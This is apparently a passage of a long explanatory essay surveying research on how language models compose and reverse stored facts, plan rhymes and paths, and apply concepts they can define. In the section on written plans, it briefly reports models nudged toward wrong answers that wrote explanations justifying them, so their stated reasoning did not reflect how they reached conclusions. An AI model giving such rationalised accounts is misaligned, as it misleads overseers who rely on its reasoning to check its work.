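Models combine two facts more successfully when one or both are familiar. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B facts such as an invented person's favourite programming language, then asked questions such as who created that language. Without writing out its reasoning, the model was right about 20 per cent of the time. It already knew the second fact, such as the language's creator, about 65 per cent of the time, so it combined the two in roughly a third of the cases where it could have. It could also combine two invented facts to some extent if they had appeared in the same training document or were both in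 its prompt.

Later models do better on facts they have already learned. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested several on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. Without writing out its reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 per cent of the two-hop questions and 34 per cent of the three-hop questions correctly. Claude Opus 4 scored 31 and 7 per cent, and did better than its successor, Opus 4.5. These scores show that transformers can combine stored facts in a single pass. But well-known facts appear in many documents and forms, so the scores are weak evidence of how models handle a fact that appeared only once in training.

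## Whether two-way training gives a model one two-way concept

If models fail at reversed questions because they only learn to predict forwards, training them in both directions should help. The most direct way is to add reversed copies of the training text, as Golovneva and colleagues did. But Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry note in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) that this can distort the statistics of the language or require someone to write paraphrases. Researchers can also leave the text alone and change which words the model has to predict. This raises scores on reversed questions, in one test to 100 per cent. Coda-Forno and colleagues looked inside the trained models to see whether they had learned a single fact that works in both directions or stored it separately for each direction.

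### Three ways to train on text with gaps

Masked language modelling hides some tokens in a passage and trains a model to fill them in from the text on both sides. BERT, an early model of this kind, hides each token with 15 per cent probability. It has no causal mask, so every position can use information from every other.

Masked fine-tuning applies the same idea to an autoregressive model. The training text contains a sentence with gaps followed by the complete sentence, and the model learns to predict the complete one token by token. It still processes text from left to right, but the end of the sentence is already in its context when it predicts the beginning.

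During training, diffusion language models hide a randomly chosen share of the tokens, anywhere from none to all. They can therefore write text by starting from an entirely blank passage and filling in a few tokens at a time. Each hidden token counts 1/t times in the loss, where t is the share hidden. In a ten-token passage, two hidden tokens would count five times each and eight would count 1.25 times each, for a total of ten either way. *Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Sahoo, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2024) shows that this loss is a mixture of ordinary masked-language-modelling losses. The method now works at a large scale, and *LLaDA2.0* (2025) describes a model with 100 billion weights.

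The sentence "femp are more dangerous than glon" could give each method the following training text:

| Method | Text the model reads | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Masked language modelling | BLANK are more dangerous than glon | femp |
| Masked fine-tuning | BLANK are more dangerous than glon / femp are more dangerous than glon | Each token after the slash |
| Diffusion | BLANK are BLANK dangerous than BLANK | All three blanks |

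### The word that has to be hidden

Coda-Forno and colleagues taught models many facts in both directions, to show the models that the relations were reversible, and held back the reverse of some other facts. Their simplest test used the invented entities from the latent-learning study, with small models trained from scratch. For the nonsense words and the fictional celebrities, they used two existing models, giving masked training to BERT-Large, which has 340 million weights, and masked fine-tuning to Gemma-3 4B, an autoregressive model from Google. The table gives the percentage of held-back reversals that each model got right. Models given ordinary next-token training scored close to zero throughout.

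| Test | Masked language modelling | Masked fine-tuning | Either method, source never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple reversal | 100 | 99.5 | 0 |
| Nonsense entities | 60.2 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4 | 45.0 | 0 |

BERT's higher scores don't show that masked language modelling is the better method, because the two models differ in size, design and earlier training.

The source is the entity that comes first in the training sentence, here "femp", and the target is "glon". The last column is more informative because it shows what happened when the researchers hid the other words as before but always left the source visible. BERT could still use the text on both sides of every gap it filled, yet no model could name the source when given the target. (In masked fine-tuning, the model had to write "femp" in the complete sentence, but it could copy the word from the version with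 gaps.) So seeing the text on both sides isn't enough unless the model also practices producing the source when it can't see it.

Hiding the source was not always enough either. In the simplest test, masked fine-tuning had some success whenever the researchers sometimes hid the source, but masked language modelling succeeded reliably only when they sometimes hid the source and sometimes the target. They also trained a masked model on examples that always showed the target, so it never had to predict it. When given the sentence to complete in its original order, this model never produced the target.

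Neither method ever completed "glon are more dangerous than BLANK" with "femp", which would be false. If the models had succeeded merely by associating "femp" with "glon", they should have made this mistake, so they take account of what the sentence claims. Coda-Forno and colleagues accept that a model which gets this right could be said to have generalised, whatever form its memory takes.

### One entry or two

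To find out what form it takes, they recorded the activity in the feed-forward parts of each model just before it supplied the missing entity. They compared the activity for each of 20 facts with the activity for its reverse and for other facts. They used cosine distance, which is 0 for two vectors that point the same way and 1 for two at right angles.

If the model stored each fact as a single entry, the forward and reverse versions should produce more similar activity than two unrelated facts do, but they didn't. After masked language modelling, the activity for a fact was about as far from that for its reverse as from that for an unrelated fact. After masked fine-tuning, facts with the same source were closer together, but the reverse was still far away. Some distance would be expected either way, because the model is about to output "glon" in one direction and "femp" in the other.

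The representations of a fact and its reverse could also be far apart but differ in a regular way. In some models of word meaning, the step from "man" to "king" is roughly the same as the step from "woman" to "queen". If a network had a similar step for reversing a fact, subtracting the reverse's representation from the original's should give a recognisable result. Coda-Forno and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell these differences from the differences between a fact and some other fact. For masked fine-tuning, the probe could not tell reversals from comparisons with unrelated facts. For masked language modelling, it mainly failed to tell them from comparisons with other facts about the same source.

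The researchers conclude that both methods probably leave the two directions stored as separate entries. The details are less certain than this general result, because the two tests give different results for which method groups facts by entity more strongly. A linear probe also can't detect every kind of regularity, and the researchers say a nonlinear link between the two directions remains possible.

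### How one entry can serve two word orders

Practice at predicting the source doesn't fully explain the success. When a diffusion model learns from "Alice's child is Bob", training sometimes hides Alice, leaving "BLANK's child is Bob". The reversed question, "Bob's parent is BLANK", puts the blank after Bob instead of before him, an arrangement the model never practised for this family. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, try to explain why the practice carries over.

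They analyse a diffusion model with a single attention layer. The score it gives to "Alice" as the word for the blank is a sum over the words it can see:

score(Alice) = Σ (attention to word w) × Y(Alice, w).

Y(Alice, Bob) measures how strongly the word "Bob" supports the answer "Alice". In most modern designs, a word's position changes how much attention it gets but not its Y. If training raises Y(Alice, Bob) from 0 to 4, and Bob gets half the attention from the blank, Alice's score rises by 2. Softmax then makes the odds of Alice e² ≈ 7.4 times higher against a word whose score has not changed. In the reversed question, Bob might get only 0.3 of the attention, but Alice's score would still rise by 1.2, making the odds 3.3 times higher.

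Jeon and colleagues prove that each training step with Alice hidden and Bob visible raises Y(Alice, Bob). They also prove that, under certain statistical assumptions, a model that attends to Bob in one order tends to attend to Bob in the other. A small enough change to the Y values for Bob, made to improve the forward prediction, also improves the reversed one. These results don't predict how many reversed questions a model will get right.

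In their experiments, a one-layer diffusion model trained on ten-token sequences got 43 per cent of reversals right, compared with zero for an autoregressive model. The researchers then changed how the model represents position. Reversed accuracy fell to 11.5 per cent with an older method that adds the position to each word's vector, which makes Y depend on where the word stands. It rose to 99.8 per cent with a method that only adjusts attention by distance. These results support the theory more strongly than the overall scores do, because the changes alter the part of the model that matters under the theory.

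The theory fits the two-entry finding because Y(Alice, Bob) and Y(Bob, Alice) are different numbers. Next-token training on "Alice's child is Bob" raises only Y(Bob, Alice), while masked training raises both because it hides each name some of the time. If training never hid Alice, it would not raise Y(Alice, Bob), which is consistent with the zeros in the last column of the table. The theory explains how the model can use one entry to answer a question in two word orders, but the model still needs separate entries for getting from Alice to Bob and from Bob to Alice.

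Jeon and colleagues don't explain how the model learns that "parent" is the inverse of "child", or why a model that has learned to get from "glon" to "femp" doesn't do so in the false sentence about glon.

Larger diffusion models also do much better than autoregressive ones on reversed questions, but they still get many wrong. Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned LLaDA (eight billion weights) and Dream (seven billion) on facts about parents and children stated in one direction. The two models got between 44 and 54 per cent of the reversed questions right, while three autoregressive models got between 0.5 and 16 per cent.

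He, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DiffER*, found the reversed scores less encouraging. After training LLaDA on statements such as "A's parent is B", and then on questions with the same wording, they asked about the same families in other ways:

| Question | Answer | Percentage correct |
|---|---|---|
| Who is A's parent? | B | 92.0 |
| Whose child is A? | B | 24.5 |
| Who is B's child? | A | 46.7 |
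| Whose parent is B? | A | 24.9 |

The second question has the same answer as the first and gives the same name, yet the model did no better on it than on the worst reversal, so direction can't be the only difficulty. On facts about companies and their chief executives, reversed accuracy was below 1 per cent. The families are real, including Johnny Depp's, so LLaDA may already have been trained on some of them in either order, which would have made the parent questions easier.

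The question-and-answer training may also have contributed to the failures. It always showed the question and hid only the answer, so the model was trained to produce B but not A. Coda-Forno and colleagues observe that chatbots commonly receive this kind of training, which may leave them less able to produce information that appears only in the questions.

He and colleagues tried to repair LLaDA by always hiding each name as a whole, adding 200 pairs in both directions and training it on sentences that linked "parent" to "child". Accuracy on "Who is B's child?" rose only from 46.7 to 49.8 per cent, and accuracy on the equivalent question about companies rose from 0.3 to 2.9 per cent.

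### Reversing a fact without training on its reverse

The Identity Bridge, which helped small models combine two facts, can also help an autoregressive model reverse one. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, kept the usual loss and design and added statements that link each person to himself or herself. They paired 100 sets of names at random and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, on three kinds of question:

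- The name of Alice's husband is? Bob. (They repeated this six times.)
- The wife of Alice's husband is? Alice.
- The name of Bob is? Bob.

They then asked the model to name Bob's wife. No training example had given Bob's name and asked for Alice's. The model answered correctly about half the time, compared with almost never when it had trained only on the forward facts.

The added statements contain no new information about who is married to whom, but they change which weights training arrives at. Ma and colleagues prove this for a one-layer model. Training such a model tends towards the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure of a matrix's size that favours simple, repetitive patterns. A simplified version with one couple shows the idea. Let the columns stand for the name in the question and the rows for the name in the answer, in the order Alice, Bob. Forward training requires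 a 1 for getting from Alice to Bob, and the identity statements require a 1 for each name leading to itself. Only x, the weight for getting from Bob to Alice, is free:

| | Question: Alice | Question: Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Answer: Alice | 1 | x |
| Answer: Bob | 1 | 1 |

With x = 0 the nuclear norm is √5, about 2.24. With x = 1 it is 2, the lowest possible, so training favours filling in the missing direction. Without the identity statements, the diagonal would not have its two 1s, and the norm would be lowest with x = 0.

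This result is an exception to the pattern so far. In training, the source is an answer only to questions that contain its own name, and the link from Bob back to the source follows from the rest of the training. The two directions still have separate weights, but in the simplified version the columns for Alice and Bob become identical, which is closer to a shared entry than anything Coda-Forno and colleagues found. Nobody has yet tested whether the same thing happens inside Llama.

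The proof also makes strong assumptions. It fixes the model's attention in advance and represents "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband", so the model doesn't have to learn the inverse relation. Ma and colleagues regard this as an idealised version of what a model learns in its original training.

The method is sensitive to the details of training. The plain statement "The name of Alice is? Alice" did not work at all. The model learned from it to copy the name in the question, so it often said that Bob's wife was Bob. The model reversed nearly all the facts when each name was a single token, but only 10 per cent when names were three tokens long. Accuracy also depended on weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small. It was 12 per cent with weight decay at 0.15, 55 per cent at 0.30 and 33 per cent at 0.45.

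### Filling the blanks in any order

A diffusion model can fill in its blanks in whatever order suits the problem. This comes closer to choosing a question at the time of use. *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best* (Kim, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Sudoku, where some empty cells follow directly from the given digits and others depend on cells that are still empty. The right order varies between puzzles and is rarely left to right.

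Their diffusion model had only six million weights. It solved 6.9 per cent of the puzzles when it filled the cells in random order, and 18.5 per cent when it always filled the cell whose most probable digit had the highest probability. A third rule chose the cell with the widest gap between its two most probable digits. Suppose one cell has a probability of 0.50 for a 5 and 0.49 for a 7, and another has 0.45 for a 3 and about 0.07 for each other digit. The second rule would fill the first cell, although 5 and 7 are almost equally likely there, while the third would fill the second cell.

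With the third rule, the same model solved 89.5 per cent of the puzzles without further training. An autoregressive model seven times larger solved 9.7 per cent. It solved 87.2 per cent when its training data included the right order for each puzzle. On harder puzzles, which needed techniques absent from the training data, the diffusion model solved 49.9 per cent and the larger model 32.6 per cent.

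This flexibility makes training harder. Kim and colleagues describe texts that begin with hidden causes and continue with observations that depend on them. For example, a text might give the colours of many points and then state whether various pairs of points differ in colour. A missing comparison is easy to fill in from the colours. But recovering the colours from a limited number of comparisons can be beyond any efficient method, according to a widely used but unproved prediction from statistical physics. A diffusion model has to be trained on both kinds of gap, much as the backward network had to factorise products of primes. Choosing a good order lets the model avoid the hard gaps but doesn't teach it to fill them, so it won't help when the user's question is itself a hard gap.

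Simple rules may not find a good order even where one exists. *Scheduling Thoughts* (2026) trained a small extra network on 1,000 Sudoku puzzles to choose which cell a diffusion model should fill next. The network did much better than the fixed rules, including the one that compares the top two digits, and better than an order based on how people solve Sudoku.

Letting a model choose the order in which it writes can make it worse at mathematics and programming. In *The Flexibility Trap*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave LLaDA up to 1,024 attempts at each problem in HumanEval, a programming test. LLaDA solved 21.3 per cent of the problems when it had to write from left to right but not when it could choose the order. The reverse was true for 0.6 per cent. With a single attempt, choosing the order often worked as well or better, so the harm comes from the attempts being less varied.

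The usual rules fill the easiest blanks first. In a mathematical argument, this means the model postpones words such as "therefore" and "since", where the argument could go several ways. When it returns to them, the words on either side already determine the argument's direction. A model that writes from left to right has to choose a direction when it reaches such a word, so different attempts explore different arguments. Filling the easiest cells first does no harm in Sudoku, because each puzzle has only one solution.

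The Sudoku results also provide little evidence about memory, because all the clues are in the grid and so count as knowledge in context. The model has to learn the rules of the game, but it never has to recall a particular puzzle from its training.

### More conditionals, with no guarantee that they agree

Masked training is close to what Patel suggested to Marblestone, a model that learns to predict every token from every other. In a ten-token sentence, an autoregressive model is trained on ten predictions. A masked model may have to predict any of the ten tokens from any selection of the other nine, which makes 5,120 possible predictions (10 × 2⁹). Because the masks are random, nobody has to guess in advance which predictions will be useful. The variety also helps the model learn more from limited data. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reports that masked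 diffusion models kept learning well from the same text for up to 100 repetitions, compared with about four for autoregressive models.

Two-way training gives a model a larger set of practised predictions, which still falls short of omnidirectional inference. Most of the models described here answered only in directions they had practised, though sometimes in a new word order, and even the Identity Bridge needed specially written statements about each couple. The models also practise only within single passages. If one document says that Russ is married to Hay and another says where Hay was born, learning to predict hidden words in either document never makes the model connect Russ with the birthplace.

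Separately learned predictions may be inconsistent with each other. With the remembered birds and fish from the first section, three numbers determine the whole table of probabilities, because the four entries must add up to 1. A masked model learns four numbers instead. From the 100 scenes, it should learn that the chance of a bird is 0.89 in a garden and 0.18 at a lake, and that the chance of a garden is 0.80 for a bird and 0.10 for a fish. The odds of a bird are then 36 times higher in a garden than at a lake, and the odds of a garden are 36 times higher for a bird than for a fish. These two ratios must match. If the model learned 0.70 instead of 0.80, the second ratio would be 21, and no collection of scenes could produce all four probabilities.

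The problem grows with the length of the text and the size of the vocabulary. *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models* (2023) shows this by counting the probabilities that each kind of model can set independently. A next-token model has exactly as many as a joint distribution needs, while a masked model has far more. In a perfectly trained masked model, these probabilities would all agree, and the order in which the model filled the blanks would not change the probability of the finished text. *CONTESTS* (2024) compared the probabilities that real models gave to short spans of words when these were estimated in different orders, and found disagreements in every model it examined.

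## Whether models work backwards from a goal

A masked model can use the text after a gap to fill it, but a model that writes from left to right has no later text to use. To work towards an ending, it has to choose the ending itself and let that choice affect the words before it. Rhyme is a convenient test because a line written without regard to its ending may leave no sensible word that rhymes. For instance, "His hunger was like a starving" can end in "rabbit" but not in "habit".

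### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Their attribution graph suggested that the model had planned the rhyme, although they had expected it to improvise by writing a plausible line and looking for a rhyme only at the last word. The word "it" activated features for its sound, and these activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features later promoted "rabbit" as the final word.

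A second graph, for the word "like", showed that the planned word also affected the middle of the line. The "rabbit" features at the line break promoted features for comparisons, which favour phrases such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the wording changed to suit the new ending.

To find out where the choice takes effect, researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature from another poem, at one position in the text at a time. The final word changed only when they did this at the line break.

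Researchers then added the feature for either "rabbit" or "green" to the model's activations in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with that word in 70 per cent of cases. It normally followed "The silver moon casts its gentle light" with "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit", "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Neither word rhymes with "light", but the model wrote a sensible line leading up to each. In another poem, adding "rabbit" produced a line ending in "timid hare", which suggests that the feature represents the animal as well as the word.

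The model thus goes from a general requirement about sound to a particular word, and then to a line that fits that word. It's less clear how often it does this on its own. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their method missed some of these features or the model doesn't always plan. The 70 per cent figure doesn't settle this, because it measures what the model does when someone else gives it a goal.

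### Two definitions and two verdicts

*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) divides planning into two parts. Forward planning creates internal activity that carries information about a later word. Backward planning uses that activity to choose the words in between. Planning counts as successful only if the activity helps cause the later word and the words in between make that word more likely.

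Researchers tested 23 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. For rhymes, they used 1,050 first lines in ten rhyme families, such as words ending in "-ick" or "-ain". To push a model from one rhyme to another, they took the difference between its average activity on lines with each rhyme and added 1.5 times that difference at one position near the end of the first line. After "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", Gemma 2 9B normally wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When they pushed it towards "-ain", it favoured "sun and rain" over "every trick".

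They also tested whether the words before a rhyme make that rhyme more likely on their own. They deleted the first line and the last word, then had the model complete what was left, in this case "And stood for years, enduring every". If the model supplies "-ick" words more often than words from the other rhyme families, the wording itself must favour that rhyme.

All 23 models did better than chance on this test. In most of them, pushing the model toward a new rhyme produced that rhyme about as often as the model normally produced the right one. The wording of the new lines also favoured their rhymes about as strongly as the original wording had favoured the original rhymes. Larger models and those trained to follow instructions generally did better.

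A second task used questions with one-word answers. Pushing a model from "eye" towards "heart" at the question mark made it write "a" more often and "an" less often before it wrote the noun. The same effect appeared in all 23 models. Maar and colleagues call such planning a universal mechanism.

*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* (2025) reaches a more sceptical conclusion. It counts a model as planning only if a single representation causes both the later word and an earlier context that suits it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use the same definition and explain what it rules out. A model reading "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and that representation may cause it to write "Austin" two words later. But the model would have written "is" next anyway, so it hasn't worked back from the goal.

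Their simplest test is whether a model chooses correctly between "a" and "an". After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should write "an" only because the word after it will be "accountant". They tested five Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights. The two smallest always chose "a", which is far more common in English. Only the largest chose "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that required it.

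Features for "accountant" were active before the model produced the article. Where "an" was correct, switching off such features made it less likely, and multiplying them by five made it more likely in cases a model had got wrong. Neither change had much effect where "a" was correct. These results could arise without planning if the "accountant" features simply resembled the output for "an". To test this, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the changes while freezing the model's other features, and the effects were much weaker. The planned word therefore seems to influence the article partly through other features that select it.

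Another objection is that the model may treat "an accountant" as a single unit. This explanation is less plausible for the prompt "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the model has to choose "is" because the answer is 1. The smaller models could work out the number but failed to make the earlier verb agree with it, writing phrases such as "there are 1 dog".

Couplets were harder. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for one rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for another. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, while the largest rhymed about 60 per cent of the time without intervention. So the larger models were planning forward. To test for backward planning, the researchers took the lines written under this intervention, removed the last word and had the model finish them while still steering it towards the new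 rhyme. It produced that rhyme no more often than when it finished the original lines, so the intervention had changed the wording without making it better suited to the new rhyme.

Both studies included Qwen3 models, but Maar and colleagues found successful backward planning in couplets, while Hanna and Ameisen found no strong sign of it. The studies define backward planning similarly, so much of the disagreement probably comes from their tests. Suppose the wording of a line raises the chance of an "-ain" ending from 2 to 8 per cent when the model can see only that line. This would pass Maar and colleagues' test, which compares the result with chance. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the push towards the new rhyme already produces that rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, so a small contribution from the wording could easily go unnoticed.

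A model may also pass the first test without planning. A first line about darkness could lead to a second line about lamps, which might well end in "light" even if the model never chose that word in advance. The definitions also differ on whether the middle words must suit the goal. Hanna and Ameisen require this, whereas Maar and colleagues count any use of the plan in choosing those words as backward planning, even if unsuccessful.

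The larger Qwen models showed some planning over short distances. In a few couplets, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen strengthened such features during children's stories, larger models often wrote whole phrases that led up to the corresponding word, though the result depended heavily on how much they strengthened the features.

They suggest that ordinary training does little to encourage planning. If a model fails to predict "an" before "accountant", the training text supplies "an" anyway, and the model can then predict "accountant". Reinforcement learning on a model's own writing might encourage planning more, because the model has to continue from its own mistakes.

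### Code, and a third definition

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) uses another definition. A feature counts as a plan if it points to a later word and if suppressing it early on changes the next word, changes at least one word in between, and removes the later word from the text. The words in between don't have to make the later one more likely.

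Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model than those that did best in the other studies, answered the "grab it" line with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". The rhyme was valid, but no feature met the definition. The features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word, so this model seems to have improvised.

The same model did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second item, which Python numbers 1 because it counts from 0. A feature for "1" was already active when the model wrote the comma after the list's name. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed. The comma was useful only because the model was about to specify which item to sort by.

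Of 60 programming tasks that the model could solve, the researchers' method classed 13 as planned, 11 as improvised and 36 as neither. A version of the model without instruction training solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. It sometimes planned for the wrong word. In one task it had two competing plans, and it gave the right answer once the researchers suppressed the wrong one.

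### A plan, or a look back at the rhyme

A model can rhyme without holding a plan throughout the line, because attention lets it retrieve the sound of "grab it" at any point. Hanna and Ameisen found this in Qwen3-14B. Near the end of the second line, features indicating that a line of verse was about to end directed attention to the end of the first line, and the model retrieved the rhyme only then.

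In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested for this difference in models from three families, with up to 70 billion weights. First they trained a simple classifier to predict the coming rhyme word from the model's activity at the line break. It worked better in larger models, but a classifier can pick up information that the model never uses. For example, Hanna and Ameisen describe a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. Its later outputs are easy to predict from its activity, though it has nothing to plan. *Before the Choice* (2026) adds that the classifier may itself have learned to reconstruct the answer.

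Ma and Rui replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a poem that had a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, replacing it at a single layer changed the rhyme in up to 63 per cent of completions. By about layer 30, control of the ending had shifted from the rhyming word to the line break, and five attention heads moved most of the information there. (A head is one of several attention calculations that run side by side in a layer.) In every other model, replacing the activity at the line break had almost no effect, while replacing it at the rhyming word usually changed the rhyme. These models had information about the rhyme at the line break, but their completions still depended on the original rhyming word.

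Size alone doesn't explain which models use the line break, because the largest, Llama-3.1-70B, was among those that didn't. Maar and colleagues likewise found that intervening at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried several versions of the original experiment on four open models with between 0.6 billion and 2.6 billion weights. Adding a feature for a rhyme word at the line break usually made the model write that word first and left the rhyme at the end unchanged. Replacing all the activity at the line break with activity from a poem with another rhyme changed the rhyme in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. He treats this as a limit on how far the Claude result extends and doesn't claim to refute it. His models were much smaller, and he could not find features by the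 same method. According to Jacopin, nobody outside Anthropic has checked the original experiment from end to end, because the model and the feature-finding network are proprietary.

These results affect how strongly the poems support the claim that models work backwards from a goal. A model that looks back at "bright" has a constraint on its next rhyme, but many words could satisfy it. The model gets from that constraint to a particular word only when it selects "night", which may happen late in the line in most of the open models. Claude's "rabbit" is better evidence because the model had a specific word ready before it began the line.

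### Climbing a tree from the goal

In a much simpler setting, researchers have identified most of the procedure a transformer uses to work backwards. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer model with 1.2 million weights to find paths through trees. Each tree had 16 nodes, with at most two branches below each node. The prompt listed the links between nodes, then gave the goal and the starting point at the top of the tree. The model had to write the path from the start to the goal, and it did so without error for 99.7 per cent of 15,000 new trees.

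Suppose the links are 9→14, 7→9, 7→5, 3→7 and 3→12, the start is 3 and the goal is 14. A forward search from 3 would have to try both 7 and 12. Going backwards requires no choice, because only one link leads to each node. The model's first layer copies the start of each link to the position of its end, so that the position for 14 also contains 9. It also copies the goal to the last position in the prompt. Each later layer can then look for the link that ends at the current node and copy its start:

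| Layer | Node the layer adds at the last position |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14, the goal |
| 2 | 9 |
| 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 3, the start |

The model now has the whole route and writes 7, the first step after 3. For the next step, it runs the procedure again.

Brinkmann and colleagues checked this account by replacing each layer's attention output with its output on a different tree. They chose trees with the same node at the height where that layer should be working, so the replacement should not reduce performance if the account is right. For paths of up to five steps, the model kept almost all of its performance.

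The model can climb at most five steps from the goal because its first layer does the copying, leaving five layers to climb one step each. When the goal is further away, the model also climbs from other nodes at the same time. It stores these partial paths at positions in the prompt that are no longer needed, and the later layers join them together. If this isn't enough, it uses a rule of thumb and tends to choose a branch that isn't a dead end.

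The model learned to start from the goal without being programmed to, even though every path in its training data ran towards the goal. It does this without any connections from higher layers to lower ones, which makes it a clear counterexample to the idea that a single forward pass can't work backwards. It also illustrates Byrnes's point about depth, since each layer can move back only one step and the number of layers is fixed.

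However, the task avoids the hardest part of working backwards, which is choosing among several earlier steps that could lead to the same goal, as most proofs require. The model never has to make that choice here, and the prompt contains every link it needs. Brinkmann and colleagues analysed only prompts that listed the links from the bottom of the tree upwards, and they don't know whether large language models use a similar method.

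### Plans in writing

A model can avoid this limit by writing out its steps. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies the same kind of task with a chain of thought, where the model writes intermediate steps before its answer. The model writes the path from the goal up to the start, then reverses it. Each written step covers one link, so a longer path takes more text instead of more layers.

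A written plan shows that a model can work backwards with the help of its own text, but not that it could do so in a single pass. The rhymes and the small tree-climbing model test the single-pass ability.

The order in which a model writes its reasoning doesn't show the order in which it reached its conclusions. Maar and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers nudged models towards wrong answers, and the models often wrote explanations justifying those answers. The answer came last in the text but had apparently influenced the steps that were supposed to lead to it. In that case the model was working back from a goal inside the forward pass, while its text looked like an ordinary argument.

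In all these experiments, the goal was either in the prompt or something the model could supply from general knowledge. Claude can choose "rabbit" without recalling any particular text, just as it can with "Austin" in the Dallas example. Planning a line around "rabbit" moves from a concept to specific wording, but it doesn't require episodic memory. A test of episodic memory would need a goal that depended on a single document. For example, a model might have to end its line with the last word of a poem that appeared once in its training data, given only a description of the poem's theme.

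## Whether a model that can state a concept can also apply it

Claude 3.5 Haiku could choose a rhyme in advance and write a line that led up to it. GPT-4o, by contrast, correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but its attempt to follow the scheme didn't rhyme. When researchers asked about the attempt, the model identified the mistake. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) calls such failures potemkins, after the Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them.

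GPT-4o could define the ABAB rhyme scheme but failed to apply it to a verse. It seems to have either had the concept and failed to reason from it to an instance, or never formed the concept from examples in the first place. The second is possible because training text contains many definitions of rhyme schemes, which a model could recite without having the concept.

### Definitions as a test of understanding

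Mancoridis and colleagues argue that an exam can test people's understanding of a subject with only a few of the possible questions because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will make the same mistake in every haiku she writes, so one question can reveal it.

To make this precise, they define an interpretation f of a concept as a function that labels every relevant definition or example as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is f*. A keystone set S is a minimal set of questions such that, for any interpretation f that a person might hold,

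if f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

A model has potemkin understanding of a concept if it correctly answers a set of questions that would be enough to show a person understands the concept, but gets other questions about it wrong. The model must then interpret the concept in a way that no person would, so an exam designed for people can't be relied on to detect the misunderstanding.

The researchers used definitions as their keystones. They chose 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as the haiku, the zero-sum game and the sunk cost fallacy, and seven models had to define each one. The models then had to classify examples, write new ones under constraints (such as including the word "gravity") and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept. The definitions were correct 94.2 per cent of the time. The table shows how often models failed at the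 other tasks after defining the concept correctly:

| Model | Classify (% wrong) | Generate (% wrong) | Edit (% wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5 | 23 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 26.5 | 38 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5 | 39 | 52 |
| Qwen2-VL | 33.0 | 62 | 52 |
| All seven | 27.5 | 40 | 40 |

The paper reports the classification figures at twice the size given here so that 100 per cent means no better than chance, since guessing would get half the answers right. A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, complains that this inflates the failures. The post halves all three columns, although the paper scaled only the classification figures.

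The post's other objections are stronger. Students can memorise a definition and pass an exam without deep understanding, so even in people a correct definition may not show that they grasp the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues partly address this by also requiring correct answers to some classification questions before crediting a model with the concept. With this stricter requirement, performance on ten further questions improved only modestly. But they didn't give the test to people. They give examples of mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make, which doesn't show how often people would fail overall.

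Some of the failures may also have little to do with concepts. Of the 791 edited examples, 630 came from game theory, where changing a table of payoffs correctly takes calculation as well as knowing what a zero-sum game is. In psychology, the right answer was whatever most of three experts decided about whether the writer of a Reddit post showed a certain bias, and that is partly a matter of judgement.

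Another test uses no outside labels. Researchers had a model write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate query whether the text was an example. GPT-4o was inconsistent 32 per cent of the time. Two models that reason in writing before they answer, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were inconsistent only about 2 per cent of the time. However, DeepSeek-R1 still failed more than half of the editing tasks, so its consistency did not ensure correct answers.

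### From a value to a decision

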